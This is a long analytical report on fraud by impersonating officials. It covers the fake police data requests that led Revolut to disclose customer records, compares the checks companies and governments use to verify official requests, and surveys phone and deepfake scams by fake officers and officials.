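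Poireault (2026) reported in *Revolut Confirms Data Breach Through Fake Government Requests* that the messages passed the technical checks on the domain and that Revolut's employees handled them as routine legal compliance. Martin calls them emergency data requests, but the rest of the press coverage describes a slower kind of request. The messages continued for about five months, according to LaC News24's *«Pec della prefettura di Reggio Calabria violata»*.

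The requests contained several warning signs. They were signed by the Polizia postale, the Italian police branch that investigates online crime, but came from a mailbox belonging to the prefecture of Reggio Calabria, although the Polizia postale has its own certified addresses. Investigators seeking bank records normally attach a judicial decree, but these requests reportedly had none. The interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi, told parliament that the mailbox was called "entilocali" ("local authorities") and that the amount and type of data requested should also have made Revolut suspicious, according to LaC News24's *Revolut, Piantedosi alla Camera*.

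According to Virgilio's *Revolut, dati rubati con la PEC della Prefettura di Reggio Calabria*, the impostors cited European rules and a supposed investigation by prosecutors in Milan, and wrote to Revolut's Lithuanian office instead of its Italian one. Revolut's European bank is based in Vilnius and holds a Lithuanian licence, so this was a plausible place to write. It may also have helped the impostors, because an employee in Italy would be more likely to know that prefectures do not investigate crimes.

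Virgilio also describes screenshots in which Revolut explained how to correct the requests and apologised for delays in sending the data. The screenshots probably came from the hackers, who had a motive to embarrass the bank, and Martin could not confirm everything they posted. If the screenshots are genuine, Revolut's staff noticed the defects in the requests but took them for clumsy paperwork, and by explaining how to fix them, showed the impostors how to write the next request.

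According to CityNow, citing the newspaper Corriere della Sera, the fraud came to light when Revolut grew doubtful and contacted the prefecture, which denied sending the requests. If Revolut had made this out-of-band check when the first request arrived, the prefecture would presumably have given the same answer.

It is still unclear how the impostors obtained the mailbox. Virgilio blames malware that steals saved passwords. Woollacott (2026), in *Revolut hands over customer data after fake government request*, cites a Reuters report that someone had created an unauthorised account inside the government domain. Piantedosi said that nobody had ever used the mailbox, which fits a newly created account better than a stolen password, though a clerk could have saved the mailbox's password and then never used it. Revolut would have seen the same valid domain in either case. The ministry needs to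 know which happened, because a second login factor protects an existing mailbox but does not stop an intruder with administrative access from creating another.

The prefecture's mailbox may have been one of many. *Revolut-Datenklau*, a German press release, says that Italy's public-sector cybersecurity team, CERT-AGID, had reported more than 650 cases of misused or illegally created official mailboxes in 2026 by June, or about four a day. A press release is weak evidence for a statistic, and most of those mailboxes may have sent ordinary spam. But a bank that trusts every message from an Italian government domain would trust messages from any of them.

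Before the fraud, Revolut may have made the opposite mistake of rejecting requests from real police. Internal documents obtained by the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT and the German magazines Stern and Capital describe reviews of its anti-money-laundering work in 2025. According to ERR's *Leedu meedia*, the documents indicate that Revolut wrongly rejected a Slovak police request about terrorist financing and a Norwegian one about €22,000 linked to drug dealing. Revolut denied all the allegations. If the documents are accurate, the bank had made mistakes in both directions, so becoming more or less willing to cooperate would not alone have solved its problem.

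### What happened to the customers

According to Poireault, the data included names, birth dates, home addresses, telephone numbers, occupations, identity documents, verification selfies, account numbers, full transaction and withdrawal histories, and reference numbers for Bitcoin wallets. Revolut said only a limited number of customers were affected and did not at first give a figure. Eastern Eye reported that press sources put the number at about 680. In October the Belarusian news site Charter97 (2026), summarising reports by Reuters and others, gave the same number and said 55 of those customers were in France.

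Martin reported that many of the people the impostors targeted were wealthy and in the cryptocurrency business. One of them, the entrepreneur Marc Zeller, complained that Revolut had recently told him to provide a lot of data or lose his account within 20 days. Anti-money-laundering laws require banks to collect much of this information, so customers can't protect themselves by withholding it.

A group calling itself "iamnotavillain" claimed responsibility. It threatened to sell the data unless Revolut paid $3 million within 24 hours, according to a Financial Times report that Charter97 summarised. That is about $4,400 per customer, more than Pwnstar's asking price for a request. Revolut would not tell Martin whether anyone had tried to extort it. In October Béatrice Cossa-Dumurgier, who runs Revolut's western European business, said the company would not pay a ransom. TechCentral.ie's *Revolut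 compensates customers who have to apply for new identity documents* reports that she said nobody had demanded one, which conflicts with the Financial Times account.

Revolut offered to pay for new identity documents. A new passport makes the copy of the old one less useful to a fraudster, but the customer still lives at the same address, and anyone with his transaction history knows roughly how much cryptocurrency he has bought.

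On 19 November 2026 the Dutch police announced that they had stopped several attempted acts of violence in The Hague and Amsterdam, which they linked to the stolen data. They had made several arrests, and the suspects included French and Belgian nationals, according to Politie's *Onderzoek naar datadiefstal bij bank Revolut* (2026). The police did not describe the incidents or say what the attackers wanted. Robbery is a plausible motive, because a cryptocurrency owner under threat can send funds to a thief in minutes and no bank can recall them.

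Revolut told Reuters that it was "deeply disturbed", according to The Straits Times' *Dutch police says they foiled attempted violence linked to Revolut data leak*. Revolut said customers' funds were untouched, which is probably true, but some customers now had to worry about their physical safety. The data included records of 36 Dutch customers. The bank offered them money for security advice and better home security, and temporary housing if necessary, according to Dagblad010's *Politie verijdelt geweldsincidenten na datadiefstal Revolut* (2026).

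The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, said in September that it had opened an inquiry after Revolut reported the breach. It does not appear to have published any findings by early December. In Italy, Sky TG24's *Revolut, aperta inchiesta. Hacker* (2026) reported that prosecutors in Reggio Calabria had opened a case over the intrusion into a public computer system. Piantedosi said his ministry might penalise the company that supplies its certified mailboxes, while Cossa-Dumurgier suggested that the weakness lay in the government agency's systems. The ministry and the bank both bear some responsibility, because the ministry lost control of a mailbox and the bank sent hundreds of people's records to it without asking the prefecture whether it wanted them.

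### The four cases compared

| Case | Route used | Check performed | Check missing | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PayPal, by March 2024 | Forged treaty request with a case number | Not public | None known | PayPal refused |
| Charter, 2025 | Lookalike domain, real officers' names, faked telephone number | Not public | Apparently, a call to the sheriff's published number | Charter disclosed a customer's details within minutes |
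| Amazon, 2025 | Email from a supposed police officer | A telephone call, if the group's recording is genuine | Possibly, an independent source for the number | Amazon says it blocked the impostor, who claims success |
| Revolut, 2026 | Real government mailbox | Technical tests of the domain | A call to the prefecture at the start, and a test of whether that office could make the request | Revolut disclosed the data of about 680 customers over some five months |

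Four cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and they are not a random sample. Hackers publicise their successes, and a company that rejects a forgery rarely has a reason to announce it. PayPal's refusal became public only because somebody posted photographs of the request.

A stolen police account is not always necessary. Exempt's group got what it wanted from Charter using a domain that anyone could have registered. Criminals who pay thousands of dollars for access to a real police mailbox presumably either target companies that check the domain or want to send many requests before anyone objects.

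### Freezing an account before emptying it

Police also ask companies to freeze accounts, and sometimes to hand over the money in them. In 2024 Donahue told KrebsOnSecurity that recent prospective customers of Kodex feared criminals would imitate these requests too. He said an impostor could use a hacked government account to ask a bank or cryptocurrency exchange to freeze a customer's funds, claiming they are linked to terrorist financing, child exploitation or an unpaid debt. Days or weeks later, the impostor would ask the company to move the money to a wallet that investigators supposedly control.

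Donahue's warning uses a hypothetical example. He named no company that had lost money this way, and he sells a service that would help prevent it. His reasoning is still plausible. The sender first asks only for a favour, not for information, and Donahue thinks that granting it makes the employee feel valued and builds their trust in the sender.

A freeze also seems safe to the employee. The money stays where it is, and the company can release it if the request was a mistake. Refusing looks riskier, because a real criminal might withdraw everything while the employee checks. By the time the second request arrives, the company has a case number, a named contact and a record of earlier cooperation. The assistant manager in the Kentucky restaurant similarly complied with small requests before terrible ones, and Revolut's staff seem to have spent months building a working relationship with people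 they believed were Italian police.

If a company freezes an account without checking who sent the request, its earlier cooperation is no reason to trust the same sender's later request to transfer the funds. A transfer is much harder to undo than a freeze, particularly if the funds go to a cryptocurrency wallet. A false freeze does some harm even if the impostor never writes again, since the customer may be unable to pay rent or wages until someone discovers the mistake.

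A company can freeze an account quickly and still delay the transfer, which is the dangerous step, until it has verified the request. It could freeze the account for a day based on a plausible message and use that day to call the agency on a number it already has. Before transferring anything, it could require a court order, confirm the order with the court, and ask the agency where the money should go, again using a known number. A real investigator loses very little by waiting, because the money is already frozen.

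## How institutions check who is asking, 2021 to 2026

A company that freezes an account for a day while it verifies a request needs something to check it against. By 2026, companies and governments had built or proposed several systems for this, from lists of telephone numbers to a Europe-wide network that carries orders for data. The systems differ mainly in what an impostor has to steal to get past them. Most make some exception for emergencies, which an impostor can try to exploit.

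### Email domains and callbacks

Checking the sender's email domain takes almost no effort and stops anyone who writes from a free webmail account, but it can't stop someone using a stolen police email account.

A callback to a known number is harder to get past, because an impostor needs control of the agency's telephone line, an accomplice inside, or a false number already in the company's records. But the employee has to ask whether Detective Harris sent a request at ten past two that morning, and hear the answer from Harris or the supervisor on duty. Asking the switchboard whether Harris works there won't expose an impostor who copied a real detective's name.

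Checking requests by phone takes staff time. Suppose Verizon had made a ten-minute call about every emergency data request (EDR) it received in the second half of 2023. It received more than 36,000 in 184 days, or about 196 a day, so the calls would have taken about 33 staff hours a day. That would require six full-time employees, plus a few more to cover nights and holidays. Verizon has around 100,000 employees, so it could staff these calls.

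The police would share the burden, because a real detective would have to be available to answer. At night, the only person on duty at a small department may be a dispatcher who doesn't know about the case.

### Request portals

A portal login shows that someone holds credentials the company issued to an official it once vetted. The company can also require a second login factor, but it has no way to make a sheriff's office secure its email.

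Security then depends on how the company vets new users. If it confirms them by sending a link to a police email address, anyone who controls that mailbox can open an account, and the company will treat that person's later requests as coming from a vetted officer.

In September 2025 a group calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters claimed to have access to Google's portal for police requests. Google confirmed that someone had created a fraudulent account there, but said it had disabled the account and that nobody had used it to make a request or obtain data. Google did not explain how the account passed vetting, so it is unclear whether a second check prevented its misuse or the intruders revealed their access before using it.

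Portals also inconvenience real police. A detective investigating online fraud may need a separate login for each of a dozen companies, and a foreign force may discover during an emergency that it has never registered. Companies therefore tend to keep an email address open for exceptions. An impostor can write to that address and claim to be locked out of the portal, so the company has to check those emails at least as carefully as it checks new accounts.

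### Shared reputation scores

Kodex, Matt Donahue's screening company, lets an official register once and send requests to many companies. It gives each official a score that rises with a record of valid requests. By November 2024, 60 technology companies were routing all their police requests through Kodex, Donahue told Krebs on Security. He said that if one customer received a fake request, Kodex could stop the same thing from happening to another.

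A score describes an account's past behavior, so a thief who takes over the account of an officer with ten years of good requests inherits her rating. A village policeman whose first request concerns a missing child starts near the bottom. A company can sensibly use the score to decide how much further checking a request needs, but it would be dangerous to grant or refuse requests based on the score alone.

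Kodex said it had processed 1,597 emergency requests in 12 months and that 485 of them, about 30%, had failed a second-level verification. Some of the failed requests may have come from genuine officers who went off shift before anyone reached them or whose cases did not qualify as emergencies, but the published account does not break the failures down by cause. The rate may also be higher than elsewhere because Kodex's customers include cryptocurrency platforms, which attract thieves. Kodex sells verification of such requests, so it has a commercial interest in reporting a high rate.

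In the same year Kodex suspended nearly 4,000 police users, including 1,521 in the Asia-Pacific region and 460 in the United States. The total is more than twice the number of emergency requests Kodex handled, so most of the suspensions must have had a cause other than an emergency request, such as a stolen password or a suspicious request of another kind. Finding where police accounts are least secure would also require the number of users in each region.

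Kodex handled between four and five emergency requests a day, compared with Verizon's 196, and careful verification is much easier at Kodex's pace. Because 60 companies share Kodex's checks, a mistake can also affect all of them. If Kodex wrongly suspends a real officer, he loses access to all 60 at once, and if it trusts a stolen account, the thief can send requests to any of them.

### Signed court orders

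In July 2021 Senator Ron Wyden and other lawmakers introduced the Digital Authenticity for Court Orders Act. They said forgers had copied judges' signatures onto false orders, then used the orders to authorise illegal wiretaps and remove genuine reviews and websites. According to KrebsOnSecurity, the bill would have required federal, state and tribal courts to put digital signatures on orders for surveillance, domain seizures and the removal of online content. It also called for money to help state and tribal courts adopt the technology.

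A court would sign each order with a private key, and a company would verify the signature with the court's public key, much as mail systems do with DKIM. A certificate from a body the company trusts would link the public key to the court. A forger could still deceive the judge or steal the key, though stealing it is difficult if the court keeps it on a PIN-protected smart card. He could also resend a genuine order, so each order would need a number and an expiry date.

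The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023. Even if it had passed, it would have done little directly about fake emergency data requests (EDRs), which contain no court order to sign. It would also have given criminals who could no longer forge warrants another reason to claim that somebody's life was in danger. Preventing fake EDRs would require police officers to sign their own requests, and someone would have to issue keys to about 18,000 American police organisations and cancel them when officers left. That would require a list of authorised people, which nobody in the United States maintains today.

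### Britain's single points of contact

Britain keeps a short list of people who may ask companies for communications data. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a detective who wants call records or a subscriber's name normally has to go through a single point of contact, a specialist who deals with telephone and internet companies for the force. Under the Home Office's code of practice, these specialists must complete training, and each receives a unique identifier. Companies can look them up to check that a request comes from an accredited specialist. For most requests, an official working for the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who is independent of the police, must also approve the application first.

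A British phone company can refuse any request that comes straight from a detective, however convincing, because police requests go through an accredited specialist. The specialist also knows which data the law allows the police to obtain, so the system checks authorisation as well as identity. It helps that the United Kingdom has only 45 territorial police forces, and each needs just a few accredited people.

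An impostor could still steal a specialist's credentials or bribe a specialist, but the urgent procedure is a more tempting target. When there is an immediate threat to life, a senior officer can approve the request within the force, and police can make it by telephone, with the paperwork to follow. The company then has to verify the caller by calling back again, though it at least has a list of people to call.

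The system costs money because forces have to train specialists and keep some of them available around the clock. It also covers only one country, so a platform in California can use the British list to check British requests, but not a message from a police mailbox in Bangladesh.

### The European exchange system

Police in one country traditionally obtained data from another through mutual legal assistance treaties. *Recent Trends in Cross-Border Data Access by Law Enforcement Agencies* (Ruohonen, 2023) reports that these requests could take months or even years, so European police increasingly wrote directly to American technology companies. The companies had to decide for themselves which foreign officers to believe. The EU's e-Evidence rules replace many of these letters with formal orders. *The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework* (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, 2026) explains that a regulation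 creates the orders and a directive makes providers name someone in the EU to receive them.

Under the rules, a prosecutor or judge must issue or validate an order for subscriber data, and a judge or court must do so for the contents of messages, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Seven days out*. Orders for message contents also require an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years, or one on a specified list. Denmark does not take part. An employee who knows these rules can reject some forgeries without finding out who sent them. Examples are an order from a Danish court and an order for message contents that only a prosecutor has approved.

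A dedicated exchange system is supposed to carry the orders. A prosecutor logs in to a national system, which sends the order through e-CODEX, an EU network for judicial documents, to the provider's representative. The representative reads it on a secure website or receives it through a direct link between computers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1550* (2025) requires encryption, digital certificates, proof of where each message came from, user authentication and logs of security events.

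A lookalike domain or a stolen mailbox should be useless against this system. An impostor would need to get into a prosecutor's account on the national system, but his orders would then carry all the right certificates. The authority can also supply a public key with its order, so that only the holder of the matching private key can read the reply. This protects the data from eavesdroppers, but an impostor inside the system could supply his own key, so the provider would need to check who issued the key.

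#### An unfinished rollout

The orders became binding on 18 August 2026, before the exchange system was ready everywhere. The law firm Bird & Bird wrote in Conventus Law that every member state had decided to use JUDEX, software that the Commission developed. That gives providers one system to connect to, but a serious flaw in JUDEX could affect every country at once. By mid-August only 11 member states had passed laws to implement the directive, six had published drafts, and ten had published neither. In June EuroISPA, a trade association for internet providers, said its members still lacked confirmed specifications and would need at least 18 months after receiving them to build their side of the system. The Italian law firm Portolano Cavallo noted in *The EU's e-Evidence Package* that Italy had not yet implemented the system.

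When the system is unavailable, authorities and providers must use another channel that is secure and "allows the recipient to establish authenticity", according to the rule as quoted by the law firm Covington. The rule does not specify which channel. Kodex's *EU Regulatory Brief* (2026) listed certified email among the candidates that spring. A few months later, it emerged that impostors had been using Italian certified email to deceive Revolut. The e-Evidence rules exclude banks, but impostors who can fool a bank's compliance team with a stolen certified mailbox could presumably do the same to a hosting company's.

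Handsche (2026) describes what an operator receives as "just an order in your inbox and a clock" in the abstract of *A Prosecutor in Another Country Wants Your Data in 8 Hours*, a talk at a November 2026 conference of network operators. ComplexDiscovery advises companies to decide in advance which authorities they recognise, what a complete order contains and who will call back to verify one that arrives outside the system. Companies may struggle even to tell which orders are valid, and an employee can hardly dismiss an odd-looking one when specialist lawyers disagree. The law firm Houthoff, in *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force*, tells providers to expect binding orders even if their representative's country has not finished its legislation. Bird & Bird thinks a provider cannot yet receive one if its country's missing legislation has prevented it from appointing a representative.

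#### Eight hours and 96 hours

The rules define an emergency as an imminent threat to someone's life, physical integrity or safety, or to critical infrastructure, according to Mondaq. The provider then has eight hours to confirm that the order is complete and authentic, find the data and send it. The Irish law firm Matheson points out that an authority in the provider's own country can usually object to orders for the more sensitive kinds of data, but has 96 hours to do so in an emergency. The provider may therefore send the data 88 hours before the objection is due. The regulation also lets some authorities issue an emergency order for subscriber data first and seek validation from a prosecutor or judge within 48 hours.

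These later reviews restrain real officials who overreach, but they don't stop an impostor, who won't submit his order for validation or notify anyone of it. If an order demands someone's messages, the provider can therefore call the authority in its own country, on a number it already knows, and ask whether the notification arrived. A missing notification doesn't prove fraud, since the rules exempt some cases that are purely domestic for the country issuing the order, but it is a good reason to make a second call.

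### Tests with false access requests

It is hard to say how often these systems fail, because a researcher who tested companies by posing as a police officer would be committing a crime in many countries. Researchers have instead tested the impersonation of ordinary citizens. European data protection law lets people request a copy of the data an organisation holds about them, and several teams have tried requesting someone else's. These requests carry no police authority, so the results can't show how companies respond to a false officer. The employee handling the request is in a similar position, though, because ignoring a genuine request and sending the data to the wrong person are both unlawful.

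Herrmann and Lindemann (2016), in *Obtaining personal data and asking for erasure*, registered invented customers on 120 websites popular in Germany, then wrote to each site as the customer from a different email domain without explaining the discrepancy. Thirty percent of the sites noticed and refused, 43% did not reply, and 25% supplied all or some of the information. About a fifth of the sites that answered sent their reply to the address on file, so an impostor would have received nothing from them even if nobody there suspected him. About 20% of all the sites would have given him the customer's data.

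Many of the sites that did not reply seem to have ignored everyone, so their silence was not necessarily a sign of careful checking. Even after the researchers followed up from the correct address, only 43% of the sites had given a complete answer by the end.

That test used a sample from 2014, under an older law than the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. In 2019 James Pavur, a doctoral student at Oxford, wrote to 150 organisations in the name of his fiancée, Casey Knerr, with her agreement. The same year, Mariano Di Martino and colleagues impersonated people in requests to 55 organisations, using forged documents or information from public sources such as social media. A fourth team, Bufalieri and colleagues, sent requests to 334 organisations and recorded which of them checked identity at all, according to *Can Authoritative Governments Abuse the Right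 to Access?* (Lauradoux, 2022).

| Test | Organisations asked | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Herrmann and Lindemann | 120 | About 20% would have sent data to the impostor |
| Pavur and Knerr | 150, of which 83 held data | About 24% of the 83 sent data without further proof of identity |
| Di Martino and colleagues | 55 | 15 (27%) gave the impostor full access to the data |
| Bufalieri and colleagues | 334 | 58 (17%) sent data without checking identity |

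The percentages are similar but measure different things. The first and third count successful impersonations, the second leaves out organisations that would have accepted a forged document, and the fourth counts organisations that made no check. None of the samples represents companies in general. Still, roughly one organisation in five failed in each test, even though the impostor had no badge and claimed no emergency.

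Lauradoux lists the checks that researchers got past in these and similar studies: copies of identity documents, confirmation by email, household bills and personal questions. He recommends a second factor, such as a code sent to a telephone, but notes that this works only if the organisation had the number before the request arrived. Data protection law, however, discourages organisations from keeping personal data just in case they need it to verify a future request.

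He also describes an attack that he did not try, for ethical reasons. A government could impersonate a dissident by issuing a genuine passport in the dissident's name, with someone else's photograph, and using it to request the dissident's data from a European company. The passport would pass any inspection unless the company already knew the dissident's face.

### Combining checks

Using several checks on a request helps only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a company receives 1,000 fake requests and applies three checks, each of which misses 20%. If the checks are independent, 200 fakes get past the first, 40 get past the second and eight, or 0.8% of the total, get past the third.

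Now suppose that the three checks are a test of the email domain, a reply asking the sender to confirm, and a login link sent to the same address. Each misses the 20% of fakes that come from stolen mailboxes, so the same 200 get past all three. The company does three times the work but stops no more fakes than it would with one check. If it replaced one of the three with an independent callback, only 40 fakes would get through.

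Each extra check will also stop some real officers. If three independent checks each wrongly reject 5% of genuine requests, together they reject about 14%. At Verizon's volume, they would wrongly reject about 28 emergency requests a day, assuming nearly all of them are genuine. A company can reduce wrongful rejections by telephoning someone when a request fails a check, before refusing it.

### Delay against wrongful disclosure

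A ten-minute callback is short compared with the time most emergency requests take. In the Louisiana arson case, Verizon took over an hour to send the records even without a callback. Ten minutes will matter in some cases, such as when someone has overdosed, but these are probably a small share of the total.

The decision is hardest when nobody answers the company's call. Whether it should then disclose depends on how many of these requests are fake and how many of the real ones can't wait, and nobody has published either figure. Suppose five of every 100 such requests are fake, and an hour's delay would seriously harm someone in two of the other 95. Disclosing at once would protect two people and expose five. If instead one request were fake and ten were urgent, the numbers would strongly favor disclosing at once. To set a sensible policy, a company should therefore start by recording how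 the requests behind its own unanswered calls turned out.

The company can also choose a response between full disclosure and refusal. It can send the answer to the agency's dispatch room, at an address or number it already has, as some of the German websites did by replying to the address on file. Someone who has broken into a detective's email account then gets nothing, while real officers can pass the information on by radio. The company can also limit the disclosure to what the emergency requires, such as a missing person's current location but not a month of call records. Or it can call the user's local police and ask them to visit. That keeps the address from the person who asked, but it could help a criminal who wants armed police sent to the house.

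### Checks after disclosure

Audits can detect improper requests only after a company has released the data. They compare the requests it received with those an agency knows it sent. The company could send each agency a monthly list of requests made in the agency's name, using a contact already on file, and ask whether the agency recognises them all. If Revolut had done this, the prefecture of Reggio Calabria would probably have discovered the fraud after one month instead of five. Audits can also expose a real officer who looks up a former partner, provided someone else reads the list.

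The EU rules require an authority that sends an order outside the exchange system to log the case number, time, sender, recipient, and file name and size in its national system, under the European Commission's specifications. An order with no matching entry would be suspicious, but someone has to compare the order with the log, and an authority that never sent an order has no particular reason to look for one.

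Notifying a user about a request for her data alerts the person with the most reason to care. She may know that the accusation is absurd or suspect someone who has been harassing her, and she can change her number or warn her family. Courts in the United States can forbid a provider to tell a customer about a warrant, subpoena or court order, but no such ban applies to an emergency request unless the police obtain one separately. Companies hesitate to notify users because doing so can alert a real kidnapper or ruin an investigation. They can delay the notice by some weeks, but that may be too long for someone whose stalker has just obtained her address.

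The EU regulation normally requires the authority that issued an order to inform the person affected, though it can delay doing so. An impostor won't send this notice, so a customer can learn about a fake order only from the provider or the real authority, after one of them has discovered it.

A company or court can quickly revoke a credential it issued itself. A company can disable a portal account in seconds, and a court can cancel a signing certificate so that any software that checks for cancellations rejects whatever is signed with it afterwards. A stolen police email address is much harder to revoke, because only the agency can close the mailbox and every company that trusts the domain has to learn of the theft separately. The company that discovers the theft should telephone the agency, since the thief could read an email about it.

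## Fake officials and synthetic voices, 2023 to 2026

A company that doubts a police request can set it aside while someone calls the police to check it. A person at home has no compliance team, and a caller posing as an FBI agent will try to stop him from consulting anyone else.

In September 2026 the FBI updated a 2022 warning about callers who pose as police officers and government officials. Between January 2025 and July 2026 the FBI received nearly 61,000 complaints about them, with losses of more than $1.6 billion (Blessing, 2026, *Police and government impostors drew nearly 61,000 FBI complaints*). Most of the callers accuse the victim of a crime or a connection to one. They threaten arrest unless the victim pays to remove the charges or to help catch the "real" criminals (Markovic, 2026, *Scammers impersonate cops, use arrest threats to extort victims*).

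The FBI counted some of the other stories separately. TechRadar's *FBI claims fake cop scams are costing victims billions* (2026) gives the overall average, and the other averages come from division.

| Story | Complaints | Reported loss | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The victim's passport or licence is about to expire | 496 | $348,000 | $700 |
| The victim missed jury duty or a court date | 6,833 | $36 million | $5,300 |
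| A doctor or other medical practitioner will lose their licence | 3,322 | $37 million | $11,000 |
| A foreign national or student faces extradition or loss of a passport | 1,809 | $140 million | $77,000 |
| All complaints | Nearly 61,000 | $1.6 billion | $26,000 |

Losses rise with the seriousness of the threat. People expect to pay a modest fee to renew a licence, but what someone might pay to avoid extradition has no obvious limit. Foreign nationals also have trouble checking the caller's identity because the caller claims to represent police or diplomats from another country. Some criminals wear uniforms and build sets that look like government offices to deceive these victims.

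### How fast the fraud is growing

The FBI's complaint centre, IC3, recorded 17,367 complaints of government impersonation in 2024 and 32,424 in 2025, while reported losses rose from $406 million to $798 million, according to MeriTalk (2026). The average loss per complaint barely changed, at about $23,000 in 2024 and $25,000 in 2025. Losses from business email compromise, by contrast, grew because the average loss rose while the number of complaints stayed fairly steady. If the September warning counts cases as the annual report does, the first seven months of 2026 brought about 28,500 complaints and $800 million in losses, roughly the total lost in all of 2025.

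The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), the main American consumer protection agency, reports slower growth. People told it that they lost about $920 million to government impersonators in 2025, up 17% from $789 million. Adding the two agencies' totals could count some complaints twice. Losses reported to IC3 nearly doubled in the same year, so part of that increase may come from victims who would previously have complained elsewhere or not at all.

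People aged 60 and over filed 27% of the government impersonation complaints that the FBI's IC3 received in 2025 but reported 52% of the losses. Older people tend to have more savings to lose. Some of the largest losses involve couriers who collect cash or gold from victims of fake officials and fake technical support staff. Losses in about 725 such complaints totaled $312 million, an average of about $430,000 each.

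Only 260 of the 32,424 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $7.1 million. As with fake executives, the true share could be much higher. But the fraud didn't need synthetic voices to reach its present size, because most people don't know what the real officer sounds like.

### Keeping the victim from checking

A victim could expose most of these callers by hanging up and dialling the agency's published number. The callers therefore keep the victim on the line throughout, refuse to speak to anyone else, and tell him not to talk to his family, his bank or the police. The demand for secrecy sounds plausible because real investigators sometimes ask witnesses not to discuss a case.

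The threat of arrest also means that a victim who suspects a fraud may still pay, because he thinks he would go to prison if he were wrong. An employee who wrongly refuses a police request rarely faces such a serious personal consequence. The victim has promised not to tell the people who might reassure him, so he has no equivalent of the fellow teachers in Milgram's experiment who refused to go on.

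Fraudsters allegedly isolate company employees too. In November 2026, American prosecutors charged three people over a $129 million fraud that used AI to imitate executives. One of them kept a handwritten script meant to persuade employees not to discuss the payment with colleagues, according to ITPro's *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud*.

Other callers invite victims to check their claims, then provide false confirmation. In a New England scam reported by Boston 25 News, a caller claiming to be from a financial institution says that someone has used the victim's identity to open an account and buy illegal firearms. He transfers the victim to a supposed FBI agent, who encourages the victim to verify the phone number. The call then cuts out, and another arrives displaying the main number of the FBI's Boston office. A victim who looks up the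 number will find that it is genuine, but would have to call it back to check whether the call came from the FBI.

The FBI's Newark office warned in September 2026 that scam callers also use the names of real agents, according to Instantnewsbellaire's *FBI Warns of New Phone Scam Using Real Agents' Names* (2026). A victim who phones the office and asks only whether the agent works there may therefore be falsely reassured.

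It is hard to tell how common these faked numbers are. The FBI's Albany office announced a 3,000% increase in reports of scam calls displaying its number, according to WAMC's *FBI warns of scammers posing as agents, targeting the elderly* (2026). The percentage means little without the starting figure, since a rise from two reports to 62 is also a 3,000% increase.

Fake officials also target people who have already discovered a fraud. In July 2026 the FBI described victims who said they would report their scammers to IC3 and then heard from a supposed FBI agent on Facebook Messenger. In another version, criminals made an AI-generated video of a senior FBI leader urging people to file complaints on a copy of IC3's website. The copy asked for a name, contact details, the type of scam and the estimated loss, so the criminals could learn who had fallen for a fraud before and roughly how much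 they had been able to pay.

### "Digital arrest" in India

Indian fraudsters have extended this isolation from hours to days. A typical caller says that the police have found drugs in a parcel addressed to the victim, or have linked his bank account to money laundering. A man in uniform then appears on a video call and tells the victim he is under "digital arrest". He orders the victim to stay on camera, speak to nobody and transfer his savings to an account where investigators will supposedly verify the money and return it.

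Indian law has no provision for "digital arrest", as Prime Minister Narendra Modi told the public in a radio address in October 2024. The figures below, which the Home Ministry gave parliament in March 2025, cover "digital arrest scams and related cybercrimes", so they include some other frauds.

| Year | Reported cases | Reported loss (rupees) | Average (rupees) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 39,925 | 0.9 billion | 23,000 |
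| 2023 | 60,676 | 3.4 billion | 56,000 |
| 2024 | 123,672 | 19.4 billion | 157,000 |

Cases tripled in two years while losses rose about 21-fold, to roughly $230 million. The average loss in 2024 was still under $2,000, but some victims lost far more. In August 2024, people posing as federal investigators persuaded S. P. Oswal, the 82-year-old chairman of the textile company Vardhman, that he was a suspect in a money-laundering case. They watched him by video for two days and staged an online Supreme Court hearing, with someone playing the chief justice. Oswal transferred 70 million rupees, and the police later recovered about three quarters of it.

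Oswal ran a large company and presumably had lawyers he could have called. They would have told him that the Supreme Court does not question suspects on Skype and that no judge orders a suspect to move his money for inspection. Like the nurses who were ordered to give an unfamiliar drug, he had to judge a procedure he had no experience of.

In October 2025 India's Supreme Court took up digital arrest scams on its own initiative, after a couple in the state of Haryana lost more than 10 million rupees to people who showed them forged court orders. That December the court told the Central Bureau of Investigation, whose officers the fraudsters often impersonate, to take charge of digital arrest cases across the country.

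### Messages from false senior officials

In May 2025 the FBI warned that someone had been impersonating senior American officials since April in text messages and AI-generated voice messages. Many of the people approached were current or former senior officials or their contacts. The sender tried to build rapport, then offered a link that was supposed to move the conversation to another messaging service but gave him access to the victim's account. He could then use the victim's contact list to find and deceive the next person.

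By December the bureau had traced such impersonation back to at least 2023. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) reports that impostors posed as White House staff, cabinet members, members of Congress and state officials, and approached officials' relatives and acquaintances. They asked about trade and security policy, offered meetings with the president, or told people that a company was considering them for its board. Then they requested copies of passports, money transfers abroad, introductions, or a code that would connect the impostor's device to the victim's contacts.

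AP reported in May 2025, citing The Wall Street Journal, that someone had impersonated Susie Wiles, President Trump's chief of staff, in messages and calls to senators, governors and business leaders, apparently using contacts obtained from her personal phone. The impostor asked one lawmaker for a list of people Trump might pardon and also requested a cash transfer, according to The Daily Beast. Some recipients heard a voice like hers, but the calls did not come from her number. There is no public evidence that anyone supplied the list or the money.

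In mid-June another impostor opened an account on the messaging service Signal with the display name marco.rubio@state.gov. Signal lets users choose any display name. He contacted at least three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them, according to a State Department cable quoted in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* (2025). He probably wanted information or access to accounts, according to the cable. No public evidence shows that the messages fooled anyone, according to Goldman (2025), in *How a deepfake of Marco Rubio exposed the alarming ease of AI*, though foreign ministries have little reason to announce such a mistake.

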